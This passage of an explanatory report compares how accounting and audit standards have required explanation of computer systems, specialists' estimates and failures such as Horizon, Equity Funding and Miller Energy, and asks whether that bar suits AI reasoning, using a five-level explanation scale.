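# How much explanation accounting and audit standards have required of complex systems, and whether the same bar suits AI reasoning

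## What auditors must know before they rely on a number

In a financial audit, an independent accountant examines a company's accounts and gives a written opinion on whether, taken as a whole, they present the company's finances fairly under the applicable accounting rules. The company's management prepares the accounts and is responsible for them, while the auditor is responsible for the opinion. Investors and lenders rely on that opinion because they have no access to the company's books and seldom have the time or training to check them.

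Auditors have long accepted numbers when they could see only part of how those numbers were produced. Examples include totals from ledgers kept by software, actuaries' forecasts of insurance claims, prices for bonds that nobody has traded in months, and the output of bank risk models. AI systems now pose a similar difficulty, because they can produce a well-argued answer through an internal process that nobody, including their developers, can fully explain. The question is how much explanation the audit rules required in the older cases, and whether that much is enough for AI.

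### Who writes the rules

In the United States, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) sets the standards for audits of listed companies. Congress provided for the board in the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, and its standards take effect only after the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal securities regulator, approves them. The American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA), a professional body, sets the standards for most other American audits. According to a notice in the Federal Register (2024), the PCAOB adopted a group of AICPA standards on an interim basis in 2003 and was still using those on auditors' general duties when it wrote their replacement two decades later.

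The International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board (IAASB) writes the International Standards on Auditing, which many countries adopt or adapt. Australia's standard-setter, the AUASB, departs from them only for compelling reasons, a policy it restates in *IAASB Proposed International Standards on Audit Evidence & Risk Response* (2026). The United Kingdom's Financial Reporting Council (FRC) issues its own versions and keeps them close to the originals. Umesh (2026), in *FRC updates UK audit and assurance standards*, reported the latest such alignment in September.

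### Assurance, materiality and evidence

Under the PCAOB's *AS 1000*, the standard on an auditor's general responsibilities, an auditor aims for reasonable assurance, which is "not absolute assurance, but a high level of assurance" that the accounts contain no material misstatement, whether from error or fraud. The auditor gets there by reducing audit risk, the risk of giving the wrong opinion on materially misstated accounts, to an appropriately low level. The PCAOB attaches no percentage to "high" or "low" and leaves both to professional judgment. It does require an auditor who cannot get enough evidence to support an opinion to decline to give one or resign.

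Materiality limits what the auditor has to look for. An error is material if there is a substantial likelihood that a reasonable investor would see it as significantly changing the overall picture. The staff of the SEC took this test from the Supreme Court in *Staff Accounting Bulletin No. 99* (1999). Many accountants had been using 5 percent of an item as a cut-off, which the staff accepted only as a starting point. In their example, errors inflate a company's profit by 4 percent, and neither management nor the auditor may dismiss them just because they fall below 5 percent. A small error can be material if it turns a loss into a profit, hides a missed forecast, keeps the company within the terms of a loan or triggers an executive's bonus. Materiality is also partly why an auditor can accept an incomplete explanation of how a number arose. A gap in the explanation matters when it could hide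 an error whose size or nature would change a reader's decision.

Audit evidence is all the information the auditor uses to reach an opinion, including information that contradicts management. The PCAOB's *AS 1105* requires it to be sufficient and appropriate. Sufficient means there is enough of it, and auditors need more when the risk of misstatement is higher and less when the evidence is of better quality. That quality, which the standard calls appropriateness, depends on whether the evidence is reliable and relevant to the point at issue. Collecting more of the same weak evidence does not help. Fifty emails from one sales manager, for example, are still evidence from a single source.

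The reliability of audit evidence depends mostly on its source. A knowledgeable outsider is generally a better source than the company, and evidence auditors obtain directly is better than evidence they get second-hand. They can recalculate a figure to check the arithmetic, or reperform a procedure that company staff carried out, without relying on anyone's account of what happened. They can also watch the staff at work, though the PCAOB warns that people may act differently when watched. Auditors routinely question company personnel too, but the answers are never enough by themselves to support a conclusion about whether a control works. An explanation is therefore rather weak evidence, and the auditor has to back it with something else.

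The IAASB is revising the international rules on audit evidence. In August it proposed changes to three standards, including a new definition of audit evidence meant for a digital environment, with comments due by December 15 (IAASB, 2026). The IAASB's *Summary Work Plan for 2024-2027* (2026) schedules the final versions for the last quarter of 2027. According to the AUASB's summary, information becomes audit evidence only after the auditor has applied procedures to it, and the auditor judges its reliability by attributes such as accuracy, completeness, authenticity, absence of bias and credibility. That list does not include an explanation of how the information was produced, though an auditor will often need one to judge the listed attributes. The IAASB also chose principles that apply to any technology over rules for particular ones, so the drafts set no separate bar for information from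 an AI system.

### Three ways to test an estimate

Some figures in accounts, such as the cash in a bank account, are close to plain facts. Others are accounting estimates, amounts that nobody can observe exactly and that rest on judgment or a model. They include allowances for unpaid debts, the values of many financial assets, and the likely cost of a lawsuit. According to the SEC's *Notice of Filing of Proposed Rules on Auditing Accounting Estimates* (2019), the PCAOB told the SEC that estimates were becoming more common and more significant, and that its inspectors kept finding deficiencies in how auditors dealt with them. The proposed rules became the PCAOB's *AS 2501*, the current American standard on auditing estimates.

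Any estimate consists of a method, data and assumptions. For example, a wholesaler's customers might owe it $10 million at the end of December, of which $8 million is not yet due and $2 million is more than 90 days late. The wholesaler expects to lose 1 percent of the first amount and 20 percent of the second, so it records an allowance of $80,000 plus $400,000, or $480,000. The method is to sort the debts by age and multiply each group by a loss rate. The data are the debts and their due dates, and the assumptions are the loss rates. Auditors call the 20 percent rate a significant assumption because the result is so sensitive to it. At 30 percent, the allowance would be $680,000.

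AS 2501 allows the auditor to test an estimate in any of three ways, or to combine them.

One way is to test the company's own process. The wholesaler's auditor would ask whether the method complies with the accounting rules and suits this kind of debt, and would ask the reason for any change since last year. The auditor would check that the list of debts is accurate and complete, then judge whether the loss rates are reasonable, separately and together, given the company's past losses, the state of the economy and the assumptions it uses elsewhere in its accounts. For the estimates that matter most to the accounts, which the rules call critical, the auditor must also understand how management analyzed the effect of changing the significant assumptions.

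Auditors can instead make their own estimate of the amount, called an independent expectation, and compare it with the company's. They need a reasonable basis for their method and assumptions. Suppose the wholesaler's auditor uses industry-wide loss figures and arrives at a range of $550,000 to $700,000. If good evidence supports that range, the auditor treats the $70,000 difference between the recorded $480,000 and the bottom of the range as a misstatement. An estimate that uses the company's data, assumptions and method is hardly independent. An auditor who uses any of the three must test that part as they would when testing the company's process.

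The remaining way is to wait and see what happens. If by the end of February the late-paying customers have paid $1.9 million of the $2 million they owed, an allowance of $400,000 against them looks far too high. Later events count only to the extent that they reflect conditions at the date of the accounts. A customer whose warehouse burns down in February may never pay, but the fire is weak evidence of what the debt was worth in December.

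Of the three approaches, only testing the company's process obliges the auditor to examine how the company made the number and to test each part. The PCAOB requires the auditor to understand that process whichever approach is used, partly so that an auditor's own estimate takes account of the factors that affect the amount. But understanding how a company arrived at $480,000 takes much less work than testing it, and the auditor can then rely mainly on comparing the number with another estimate or with what customers later paid.

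The PCAOB's older standards, which date from 1988 to 2003, already contained the same approaches, and the IAASB's international standard on estimates, *ISA 540 (Revised)*, has its own version of them. CPA Ireland's *Info in implementing revised ISA 540* (2020) lists them for its members as testing management's process, developing one's own estimate, and reviewing subsequent events.

Auditors have some reason to prefer the approaches that look less closely at the company's reasoning. In the SEC notice, the PCAOB worried that auditors anchor on management's figure and give too much weight to evidence that confirms it. An auditor who spends three weeks following a company's argument step by step can easily be persuaded by it. An independent estimate or a later payment gives the auditor a figure that doesn't depend on that argument. But an independent estimate can miss the same risks the company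 missed, for example if both relied on loss rates from the same good years. Later events often come too late to help, because the auditor has to sign within months and a pension promise may take 50 years to settle.

### Five levels of explanation

The audit standards contain no scale for how much an auditor knows about why a system gave a particular output. This report uses its own five-level scale to compare cases as different as a payroll program and a language model. The table's example is a website that values used cars. A seller enters a five-year-old hatchback with 70,000 miles on it, and the site values it at $9,900.

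| Level | What is known | The car valuation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The output and its maker's credentials | The seller sees $9,900 and knows that a long-established price guide runs the site. |
| 2 | The stated method, data and assumptions | The site explains that it averages recent sales of the same model and age, deducts money for mileage above the average, and assumes ordinary wear. |
| 3 | How outputs respond to inputs | The seller enters 80,000 miles instead, and the price drops to $9,300. |
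| 4 | The complete logic, open to inspection and rerun | The firm hands over its formula and sales records, and the seller reproduces the $9,900. |
| 5 | The internal mechanism, understood | The seller can say what each step does: the average car sold for $10,500 with 60,000 miles on it, and each of the extra 10,000 miles takes off 6 cents. |

An auditor who tests a company's process must reach level 2, and part of level 3 if they have to examine how management varied its assumptions. Recalculating the figure from the company's own formula requires level 4. The other approaches can yield strong evidence with much less explanation. If the hatchback sells next week for $9,850, the seller has good reason to think the valuation was sound, even if they know nothing beyond level 1. But one sale is evidence for only that valuation, and trusting the site in general would take a long record of sales.

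For a formula, levels 4 and 5 are equivalent. Somebody chose each term and can say what it stands for, so a person who reads the whole formula understands the mechanism. A specialist may need weeks to follow a spreadsheet with 40,000 cells, but every cell still holds an instruction that a person wrote for a purpose.

Now suppose the site replaces its formula with a neural network, a program that turns inputs into an output through a long series of simple arithmetical steps, using numbers called weights. A training procedure, not a person, sets the weights, adjusting them little by little until the network's outputs fit a large set of examples, here a few million past sales. The firm can hand over every weight, and the seller can run the network again and get exactly $9,900. (With a language model, which usually picks its words partly at random, the seller would also need to fix the random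 choices.) This fully meets level 4. It falls short of level 5 because no weight means "6 cents a mile." The effect of mileage is spread across thousands of weights that also carry the effects of age, model and region, so a person could read them all without learning why this car came out at $9,900 and not $9,000.

Mechanistic interpretability research tries to close this gap by identifying the computations inside a neural network that produce its outputs. Researchers record the network's internal activity, look for patterns that seem to represent something, and then alter a pattern to see whether the output changes as they predicted. With the car network, they might find a pattern that appears to track mileage, suppress it, and check whether the price stops responding to mileage. This goes further than a post hoc explanation, which identifies after the fact the inputs that most affected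 an output but doesn't describe the processing in between. Researchers have made progress, but nobody yet has a complete account of this kind for a large language model.

Reaching level 5 would not show that an answer is right. The seller may understand the 6-cent deduction perfectly, and it may still be the wrong deduction for a diesel car. The neural network that nobody understands may well predict sale prices better than the formula does. But understanding the mechanism gives some basis for predicting how the system will behave on cases unlike any it has handled, where past results are least informative. How much that is worth depends on how unusual the next case is and how serious a mistake would be.

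Each case in the following sections ends with its level on the scale and the evidence that stood in for any missing explanation. In most of them, someone could have supplied more explanation if the auditor had insisted, but nobody can supply level 5 for the AI systems of 2026. The question for this report is whether the bar that accounting and audit standards set for those older systems is defensible for accepting an AI system's reasoning even without that level of explanation.

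## Accounts kept by computer

In 1954 General Electric began running a payroll on a computer, probably the first company in the United States to keep accounts that way. When clerks kept accounts by hand, an auditor could follow a worker's wages from the time card through the arithmetic to the ledger, because every step was written on paper. With the computer, an auditor could see the time cards that went in and the printed list of payments that came out, but the steps in between were in a program that few auditors could read.

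### Around the computer and through it

Many auditors ignored the program. They picked some time cards, worked out the pay by hand and compared their answers with the printout. The profession called this auditing around the computer. Mair (1971), in *New techniques in computer program verification*, described it as treating the computer as a "black box" and thought it was usually the cheapest method where it worked. It did not work for systems that lost track of the original records during processing, which left the auditor with nothing to compare, or for systems so large that a sample would miss rare events.

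Auditing through the computer meant testing the program itself. With test data, the auditor feeds the program made-up transactions whose correct results are known. In parallel simulation, the auditor writes a second program that follows the same rules, runs the company's real data through it and compares the two sets of results. Auditors could also review the controls around a program, such as who may change it and who approves the changes.

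Suppose a company has 2,000 hourly workers. It pays $20 an hour, and $30 for each hour beyond 40 in a week, so a worker who puts in 45 hours should earn $950 that week. The table shows how each method would deal with four faults.

| Fault | 50 time cards checked by hand | Test data | Parallel simulation of the whole payroll |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overtime starts after 45 hours, so a 45-hour week pays $900 | Almost certain to find it | Finds it if the auditor enters a week of more than 40 hours | Finds it |
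| The program accepts impossible entries, such as 450 hours | Misses it unless the sample includes such a card | Finds it if the auditor thinks of trying one | Finds it only if such a card came in and the auditor's program rejects it |
| A hidden instruction adds $200 a week to the programmer's own pay | Has a 2.5 percent chance of finding it | Misses it unless the auditor enters the programmer's employee number | Finds it |
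| A manager has invented an employee and submits time cards for them | Misses it | Misses it | Misses it |

Sampling is likely to catch a fault that affects many people but likely to miss one that affects a single person. If one worker in ten does overtime, the chance that 50 random cards include no overtime is about half of 1 percent. An auditor reviewing controls might learn that the programmer could change the live program without anyone's approval, but this would show only that theft was possible, not that it had happened.

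Mair reported real cases of this sort. A programmer at a savings institution rounded depositors' interest down to the penny and sent the fractions to his own account. The auditors' samples did not reveal this because the auditors were not looking for fractions of a penny and never happened to test his account. At a commercial bank, test data confirmed that a loan program's checks all worked as specified, but a separate analysis of the loan file found negative balances, one of them $30,000. The program's designers had not expected a loan balance to go negative, so the program had no check for it, and the test missed the problem because it followed the program's design.

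Mair favored parallel simulation and had a commercial reason to, since the article appeared in the magazine of Touche Ross, an accounting firm that had built software for the purpose. Mair rejected reading the program line by line, which would have given the auditor the complete logic, level 4 on the five-level scale. Mair saw little value in this because the logic was hard to follow in that form and a reader who didn't know what to look for would overlook obscure faults. Mair also excluded the computer maker's own software, such as the operating system, from the audit, considering it far too complex for audit staff. Although the full explanation was available, auditors found that comparing results gave them better evidence for less work.

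Practice changed slowly. EDP Analyzer (1977) still complained that internal auditors tended to "audit around" the computer and saw their job as checking paper.

### Equity Funding

No method detects the invented employee in the table, because the program is working correctly on false data. Equity Funding Corporation of America, a Los Angeles company, recorded invented life insurance policies in the same way.

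Equity Funding sold mutual funds and insurance as a package. A customer bought fund shares, borrowed against them and used the loan to pay the insurance premiums. From the mid-1960s, executives inflated the company's profits with bookkeeping entries for commissions that nobody had earned. Those entries brought in no cash, so around 1970 the executives began to invent insurance policies and sell them to other insurers, called reinsurers, which paid cash up front in return for most of the later premiums. Since the policyholders did not exist, the company had to pay those premiums itself, and it raised the money by inventing more policies. Staff also reported some of the imaginary customers dead and collected on the claims.

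The computer made it practical to create false policies in bulk. Staff created the records, many by altering copies of real ones, and gave them a code, 99, that kept the billing system from sending bills. When auditors picked policies from the long printouts they were shown and asked for the paper files, staff said the files were in use, then forged the documents overnight.

The fraud collapsed in the spring of 1973, after a former employee, Ronald Secrist, described it to New York's insurance regulator and to Raymond Dirks, a securities analyst. By then about 64,000 of the 97,000 policies on the books were false. The company's bankruptcy trustee, Robert Loeffler, concluded in 1974 that auditors who had done their job properly would have caught the fraud years earlier. In 1975 a jury convicted three of the auditors. A special committee of the AICPA reported the same year that customary procedures,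 properly applied, would have given reasonable assurance of detecting the fraud, and that auditing standards needed little change.

The facts mostly support the committee, although the AICPA wrote those standards and so had an interest in finding them adequate. Executives at Equity Funding had the false commissions entered by hand with nothing to support them, and the programs did what their users instructed, though the press called it a computer fraud. The auditors would probably have exposed the false policies by writing to a few hundred policyholders at addresses they had found for themselves, or by trying to trace the premiums to the bank.

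A fuller explanation of the software would have helped somewhat. An auditor who learned how the billing system treated code 99 could have asked why so many policyholders never got a bill, but would still have needed evidence from outside the company to learn that the policyholders did not exist.

### SAS 3 and general controls

In December 1974 the AICPA issued Statement on Auditing Standards No. 3 (SAS 3), on electronic data processing. If a client used a computer for significant accounting work, the auditor now had to consider it when evaluating internal control. SAS 3 distinguished general controls, which cover all of a client's programs, from application controls, which apply to one task. For example, a payroll program's rejection of a 450-hour week is an application control. Auditors did not have to read any programs, and those who chose not to rely on the computer's controls could test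 the results in other ways.

SAS 48 replaced SAS 3 in 1984 and merged the computer rules into the general standards, on the view that a computer changes an auditor's methods but not what the auditor has to establish. In 2001 SAS 94 dealt with companies that handle orders, shipping and billing electronically, with little evidence outside the system. Checking these companies' results may not be enough, in which case the auditor also has to test the controls. Current American and international standards contain the same requirement.

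Auditors now speak of IT general controls and usually sort them into three groups:

- **Access.** The payroll programmer cannot alter the live program or anybody's rate of pay.
- **Program change.** One person writes a change, another tests it, a manager approves it, and somebody other than the programmer installs it.
- **Operations.** The weekly run finishes, staff follow up any failures, and the company keeps backups.

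These controls let an auditor test an automated control once and keep relying on it. A clerk who applies the overtime rule correctly on Monday may get it wrong on Friday, so the auditor has to sample the clerk's work across the year. A program, as Mair put it, performs the same functions the same way each time in the same circumstances, though auditors must check it again after every modification. Under *AS 2201*, the PCAOB's standard on auditing internal control, the auditor tests the automated control to set a baseline. In later years the auditor may skip the test after confirming that the control has not changed and that the general controls still work, but has to set a new baseline from time to time.

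The general controls give the auditor reason to believe that the program tested in March is the same one that ran in November. If the programmer could have swapped the program in June, the March test is weak evidence of how the program worked in November. The argument also depends on Mair's phrase "under the same circumstances," because a test covers only the conditions that the auditor tried. A program that works perfectly on one terminal may fail when two terminals update the same record, or when the telephone line drops halfway through a payment.

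### Relying on somebody else's computer

Many companies send their payroll to an outside processor, which may have thousands of clients. If every client's auditor tested the processor's controls separately, the tests would take up most of its time. So the processor hires one auditor, called the service auditor, to examine its controls and write a report that all the clients' auditors can use. In the United States, SAS 70 set the rules for these reports from 1992 until newer standards replaced it in 2011. Americans now call them SOC 1 reports. The equivalent international standard is ISAE 3402.

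A type 1 report covers a single date. The service auditor gives an opinion on whether the processor has described its system fairly and whether its controls would meet the stated objectives if people followed them. A type 2 report also covers whether the controls worked over a period, usually six months or more, and lists the tests and their results, so only this type gives a client's auditor evidence that the controls operated. For example, a type 1 report might confirm that as of June 30 the processor required a manager's approval for every program change. A type 2 report for January to September might add that the service auditor examined 25 changes and found two without approval.

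The client's auditor still has to check whether the two unapproved changes affected the payroll program. If the client's year ends in December, the auditor also needs evidence for the three months the report doesn't cover. The processor will also have assumed that clients do certain things themselves, such as checking the list of employees before each run, and the auditor has to find out whether this client did.

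The client's auditor ordinarily never sees the processor's program code, the other clients' transactions or the service auditor's working papers. If the processor uses a subcontractor, the service auditor's report may leave out the subcontractor's controls. The processor's management also chooses the control objectives, although the service auditor must consider whether they are reasonable. A clean report therefore means that certain controls met certain objectives, not that every calculation was right. Audit firms that certify AI tools for their staff, and banks that buy models from vendors, also ask people to rely on systems they have not examined themselves.

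### Horizon

In 1999, Britain's state-owned Post Office began installing an accounting system called Horizon in its branches. ICL, later part of Fujitsu, supplied it. Subpostmasters, the self-employed people who ran most branches, entered each transaction, and Horizon calculated how much cash the branch should hold. If the system showed £12,000 and the subpostmaster counted £9,500, the Post Office demanded the missing £2,500.

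The Post Office treated shortfalls shown by its Horizon computer system as real losses and told courts that the system was robust. Between 1999 and 2015, courts convicted more than 900 people in cases that relied on Horizon data. The Post Office itself prosecuted about 700 of them.

In 2011 Ernst & Young, the auditor of the Post Office's accounts, warned management of weaknesses in the controls at its IT suppliers, including those over program changes and privileged access. Formal assurance reports on Fujitsu's controls, under ISAE 3402, began only with 2012, when Horizon was more than ten years old and most of the prosecutions were over. They covered the infrastructure services that supported Horizon, so a court could not have used them to establish whether the software had calculated a particular branch's balance correctly on a particular day. Deloitte reviewed the existing assurance for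 the Post Office in 2014, but it worked from documents and did not test the system.

Materiality made the mismatch worse. A false shortfall of £2,500 is trivial in the accounts of a business with revenue of about £1 billion, and an auditor could miss hundreds of such errors and still give a correct opinion. The same shortfall could bankrupt a subpostmaster or send them to prison, so a criminal trial needed much stronger evidence than the company's accounts did.

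The people harmed by the errors brought them to light. A trade magazine published seven subpostmasters' stories in 2009. Under pressure from members of Parliament, the Post Office hired Second Sight, a firm of forensic accountants, which reported in 2013 that defects had affected 76 branches. A group of 555 claimants then sued, and their lawyers obtained Fujitsu's internal records of known errors. In December 2019 Mr Justice Fraser found that bugs had caused false shortfalls many times, and that Fujitsu's staff could alter a branch's accounts remotely without the subpostmaster's knowledge. One bug, known from a branch at Callendar Square in Falkirk, stopped the branch's terminals from sharing their records properly. Such faults appear only under particular conditions, so an ordinary test can miss them.

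The Court of Appeal overturned 39 convictions in 2021 and criticized the Post Office for failing to disclose what it knew about Horizon's problems. Parliament quashed hundreds more by statute in 2024. The Post Office's software problems may have started before Horizon. The Labour peer Lord Beamish told the House of Lords in March 2026 that Capture, an earlier program used in some branches, had also been faulty, and that the Post Office was opposing the first Capture appeal (Parallel Parliament, *Victims and Courts Bill Debate*, 2026).

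### The English presumption about computers

Mair told auditors in 1971 that accuracy "cannot be assumed." *Computer says guilty* (Green, 2023) explains that English criminal courts, by contrast, presume a computer was operating correctly unless there is evidence to the contrary.

Until 2000, section 69 of the Police and Criminal Evidence Act 1984 required proof that a computer had been working properly. In 1995 the Law Commission, which advises on law reform, consulted on replacing that rule with a presumption that computers work. Computer Weekly has reported that the Post Office was among the prosecuting bodies the Commission consulted. Parliament repealed section 69 in 1999, and the repeal took effect while the Post Office was still installing Horizon.

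The threshold for challenging the presumption that a computer was working correctly is low in principle, according to Mason in *The presumption that computers are reliable*, and once a defendant meets it, the prosecution must prove that the evidence is reliable. In practice, the challenge is often "insurmountable," according to *The legal rule that computers are presumed to be operating correctly* (2022), particularly when a large institution runs the system. Subpostmasters needed evidence of a fault to rebut the presumption, and that evidence was in Fujitsu's files. Better disclosure might have prevented many of the convictions even with the presumption in place, but disclosure depends on the party with the most to lose from it.

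In *Use of evidence generated by software in criminal proceedings* (2025), the Ministry of Justice asked for views on the presumption. In March 2026 Baroness Chakrabarti, a Labour peer, proposed to abolish it. Under her amendment, a court could admit computer evidence if nobody challenged it, if nobody reasonably could, or if the court was reasonably satisfied that it was reliable. Lord Arbuthnot, a longtime campaigner for the subpostmasters, cited a letter from the minister on the law abroad. According to the letter, Germany requires systems to meet formal test protocols before courts rely on their output, and France requires proof that digital evidence is reliable and unaltered. He understood that the minister preferred to act through court rules. He accepted that this might be right, but it left in place what he called an "absurdity." Chakrabarti withdrew the amendment, as Parallel Parliament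 records.

Successive governments have had a practical reason for keeping the presumption. Almost every criminal case now involves some computer evidence, and ministers of both main parties have argued that changing it would slow prosecutions, as Parallel Parliament's collection of Baroness Kidron's speeches on the bill shows. The judges and lawyers who write the court rules share this worry, and in May they discussed the "potentially severe consequences" of requiring proof in every case that a computer had worked correctly, according to the Criminal Procedure Rule Committee's *1 May 2026 minutes*. That is a good argument against bringing back section 69 as it stood, but a weaker one against Chakrabarti's version, which would require proof only after a reasonable challenge.

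At that meeting, the committee approved draft rules for ministers to discuss with the peers concerned. Its agenda describes them as encouraging compliance with existing conditions for admitting evidence, so they would not abolish the presumption. The draft rules were not included in the next set of amendments, the *Criminal Procedure (Amendment) (No. 2) Rules 2026*, most of which took effect on October 5. Those amendments make no change to the part on hearsay, where the draft belonged. The bill did not abolish the presumption either.

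Auditors of computer-kept accounts usually work at levels 2 and 3 of the scale. They know the rule a program is meant to apply and can see how it responds to inputs they choose. They rely on recalculation, general controls and other auditors' reports in place of level 4, which the software's owner could supply by opening the code. The subpostmasters had level 1, which was a figure on a screen and the Post Office's word that the system was sound. They had almost no evidence to dispute either until their lawyers obtained Fujitsu's error records.

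## Specialists' work as audit evidence

An auditor who doubts a payroll total can recalculate it. Recalculating an engineer's estimate of the oil under a field is much harder, because it takes training that auditors don't have. Audit standards call the people who produce such figures specialists. From 1975 to 2020, American rules let auditors accept a specialist's findings once they understood how the specialist had reached them, usually without having to judge whether the method and assumptions were right.

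### Understanding the method without judging it

The AICPA's *Using the work of a specialist* (1975), known as SAS 11, defined a specialist as a person or firm with special skill or knowledge in a field other than accounting or auditing. Its examples were actuaries, appraisers, attorneys, engineers and geologists. Auditors then used specialists mostly for pension obligations, insurance reserves, and oil, gas and mineral reserves, according to the SEC's *Public Company Accounting Oversight Board; Notice of Filing of Proposed Rules* (2019).

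SAS 73 replaced SAS 11 for periods ending on or after December 15, 1994. The specialist was still responsible for whether the methods and assumptions were appropriate and reasonable, and the auditor for understanding them. The PCAOB took over the standard in 2003, and auditors knew it by its section number, AU 336.

Suppose a cement company buys a limestone quarry for $30 million. In its accounts, the company spreads that cost over the stone it expects to extract. Its geologist estimates that the deposit holds about 67 million tons, of which the company can extract 90 percent, or 60 million tons. The cost is then 50 cents a ton, so the company records an expense of $2 million in a year when it extracts 4 million tons.

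The PCAOB's *Using the Work of a Specialist* contains the full text of AU 336. The quarry's auditor would have followed these steps:

1. Under paragraph .08, the auditor considered the geologist's license, reputation among peers and experience with this type of work.
2. Under paragraph .09, the auditor learned what the geologist had set out to estimate, which methods and assumptions the geologist used, and how they compared with last year's. The auditor also asked whether the work suited the purpose. An estimate made to plan next year's digging, for example, might cover only one corner of the deposit.
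3. Under paragraph .10, the auditor looked for ties that let the company control or influence the geologist, such as employment, ownership or family.
4. Under paragraph .11, a tie did not rule the work out. But if it might impair the geologist's objectivity, the auditor had to examine some or all of the assumptions, methods or findings, far enough to establish that the findings were "not unreasonable," or hire another specialist to do so.
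5. Under paragraph .12, the auditor tested the data that the company had given the geologist, such as drilling records, and evaluated whether the findings supported the figure in the accounts. The auditor would then ordinarily use the findings, unless this work had made them look unreasonable.

The auditor could then reasonably conclude that the evidence was sufficient. If the geologist's findings differed materially from the accounts and further work did not resolve the difference, the auditor ordinarily had to qualify the opinion or decline to give one. An ordinary clean report could not mention the geologist, because readers might have thought the auditor was sharing responsibility for the opinion.

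An auditor could follow these steps and still miss an unrealistic assumption. Suppose the company has extracted only 60 percent of the stone at its other quarries. At that rate this one would yield about 40 million tons, the cost would be 75 cents a ton, and the year's expense would be $3 million. An auditor following AU 336 had to know that the geologist assumed 90 percent and compare that with any figure used the year before. But the auditor did not have to compare it with the company's record at its other quarries, at least if the geologist had no worrying ties to the company. The rules were stricter for fair values, roughly the prices that assets would fetch in a sale. An auditor who tested the company's process for estimating fair values had to evaluate the specialist's significant assumptions as if the company had made them.

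### Miller Energy

In late 2009 Miller Energy Resources, a small oil and gas company in Tennessee, bought wells and equipment in Alaska for less than $5 million, including the liabilities it took on. Accounting rules required it to record the assets at fair value, so a buyer that paid less than fair value could report a gain. Miller valued the assets at $480 million and reported a gain of $277 million after tax.

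Miller's chief financial officer based most of that value on a report by an outside firm of petroleum engineers. The engineers had followed the rules for a supplementary disclosure that oil companies publish with their accounts. Those rules prescribe the oil price and a 10 percent discount rate so that readers can compare companies. A buyer would use the prices it expected and pay less for a riskier field. In its order against the company, the SEC found that the engineers had expressly stated that their report was not an opinion of fair value. The head of Miller's Alaska business had knowingly understated the expenses in the report, and the chief financial officer had added $110 million of equipment that the report already included.

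KPMG became Miller's auditor in 2011 and gave the accounts a clean opinion. In August 2017 it agreed to pay more than $6.2 million to settle charges that it had failed to audit them properly, and the partner in charge also settled (SEC, 2017). The payment included a $1 million penalty, and KPMG neither admitted nor denied the charges, according to Fox Business' *KPMG Pays SEC $6.2 Million For Miller Energy Audit Failures*.

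An auditor could have found most of these errors without knowing petroleum engineering. The disclaimer was in the report. Comparing the equipment list with the report would have exposed the double counting, and checking the field's past operating costs might have exposed the understated expenses. The purchase price was about 1 percent of the reported value, which was reason enough to investigate. AU 336 already required auditors to consider whether a specialist's work suited its intended purpose, and the fair value rules required them to evaluate the assumptions. The existing bar for explanation was therefore high enough for the auditors to have caught this case if they had met it.

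### The rules since 2020

The PCAOB began consulting on new rules in 2015, proposed them in 2017 and adopted them in December 2018. They apply to audits of fiscal years ending on or after December 15, 2020. The PCAOB (2018) warned when it adopted them that auditors might miss material errors in estimates if they did not properly oversee or evaluate specialists' work.

The board objected that AU 336 applied the same rules to a company's specialist, who helps produce a figure, and to an outside specialist hired by the auditor, who helps check it. The board also objected that the standard let auditors do the same modest amount of work on a company specialist's estimate whether the risk of error was low or high. As a result, audit firms' practices had diverged. Some larger firms evaluated the methods and assumptions of companies' specialists anyway, often with help from specialists on their own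 staff. Smaller firms typically did not evaluate the methods. They mostly made inquiries, for example by sending the specialist a questionnaire about qualifications and ties to the company.

The rules now depend on whom the specialist works for, as the PCAOB's *Considerations for Audit Firms Using the Work of Specialists* (2025) explains.

| Who uses the specialist | Earlier rule | Current rule |
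|---|---|---|
| The company, which employs or hires the specialist | AU 336, later renumbered AS 1210: understand the methods and assumptions, test the company's data, ordinarily accept the findings | AS 1105, Appendix A: test the company's data, and evaluate outside data, significant assumptions and methods |
| The auditor, who hires an outside specialist | The same as for the company's specialist | AS 1210, rewritten: agree on the work, assess skill and objectivity, review the results |
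| The auditor, whose firm employs the specialist | AS 1201: supervise the specialist like anyone else on the team | AS 1201, Appendix C: supervise, with specific steps for briefing the specialist and reviewing the work |

The biggest change is that an auditor who relies on the work of the company's specialist must now evaluate whether the specialist's method is appropriate and the significant assumptions are reasonable. The auditor judges an assumption by comparing it with relevant information, such as accepted practice in the specialist's field, market data and the company's experience. The quarry's auditor would have to compare the geologist's 90 percent with the company's record of 60 percent and ask about the difference. The geologist may have a good answer, for instance that roads and houses blocked part of the other deposits.

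The auditor needs more evidence when the risk of material misstatement is higher, when the specialist's work matters more to the auditor's conclusion, when the specialist is less able, and when the company has more power to influence the specialist's judgment.

In the SEC notice, the board gives the example of an experienced petroleum engineer who works for an oil company and reports to its chief financial officer. A substantial part of the engineer's pay depends on the company's earnings. The engineer's estimate of reserves affects several parts of the accounts, and the auditor rates the risk as high, so the auditor must concentrate on the data, assumptions and methods most open to error or to pressure from management. The work of an experienced actuary from a respected outside firm with no other ties to the company needs less scrutiny, even if the risk is also high and the work is just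 as important. An appraisal of one building that secures a large loan deserves more attention than an appraisal from a file of small, safe mortgages.

The auditor may use the work of a specialist whom the company can influence, but has to examine it more closely. An auditor who distrusts the work can instead make an independent estimate or turn to another specialist. A disclaimer in a specialist's report ordinarily calls for more work by the auditor. The board gives the example of a report containing a warning that its values do not indicate fair value. Such a report generally would not be enough to support a fair value in the accounts, but Miller's auditors mistakenly treated one as sufficient.

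The PCAOB's *AS 1210* is stricter about the ability of specialists the auditor hires, and the auditor should not use one who lacks sufficient skill. The two must agree on who will test the data and who will evaluate the assumptions and methods, and the auditor must document the agreement. The auditor then reviews the specialist's report and checks that its conclusions are consistent with the work behind them and with the other evidence. If ties to the company leave the specialist with little objectivity, the auditor has to evaluate the work as if the company's own specialist had done it.

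The international standards already separated the two roles. ISA 500 covers an expert whose work management uses, and ISA 620 covers the auditor's expert, whether on the firm's staff or hired from outside. Under ISA 500, the auditor evaluates the expert's competence, capabilities and objectivity, understands the work, and evaluates whether it is appropriate as evidence, all "to the extent necessary" given how much the work matters. This leaves more to judgment than the American rule, which has four factors and separate duties for data, assumptions and methods. ISA 620 is more detailed and requires the auditor to evaluate whether the expert's significant assumptions and methods are relevant and reasonable, and to check any source data that matter to the result.

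### Judging another profession

The board's proposal drew 35 comment letters. Many commenters supported stronger rules in principle. A committee of FEI, an association of finance executives, backed the effort but found parts of the wording vague and feared inconsistent practice.

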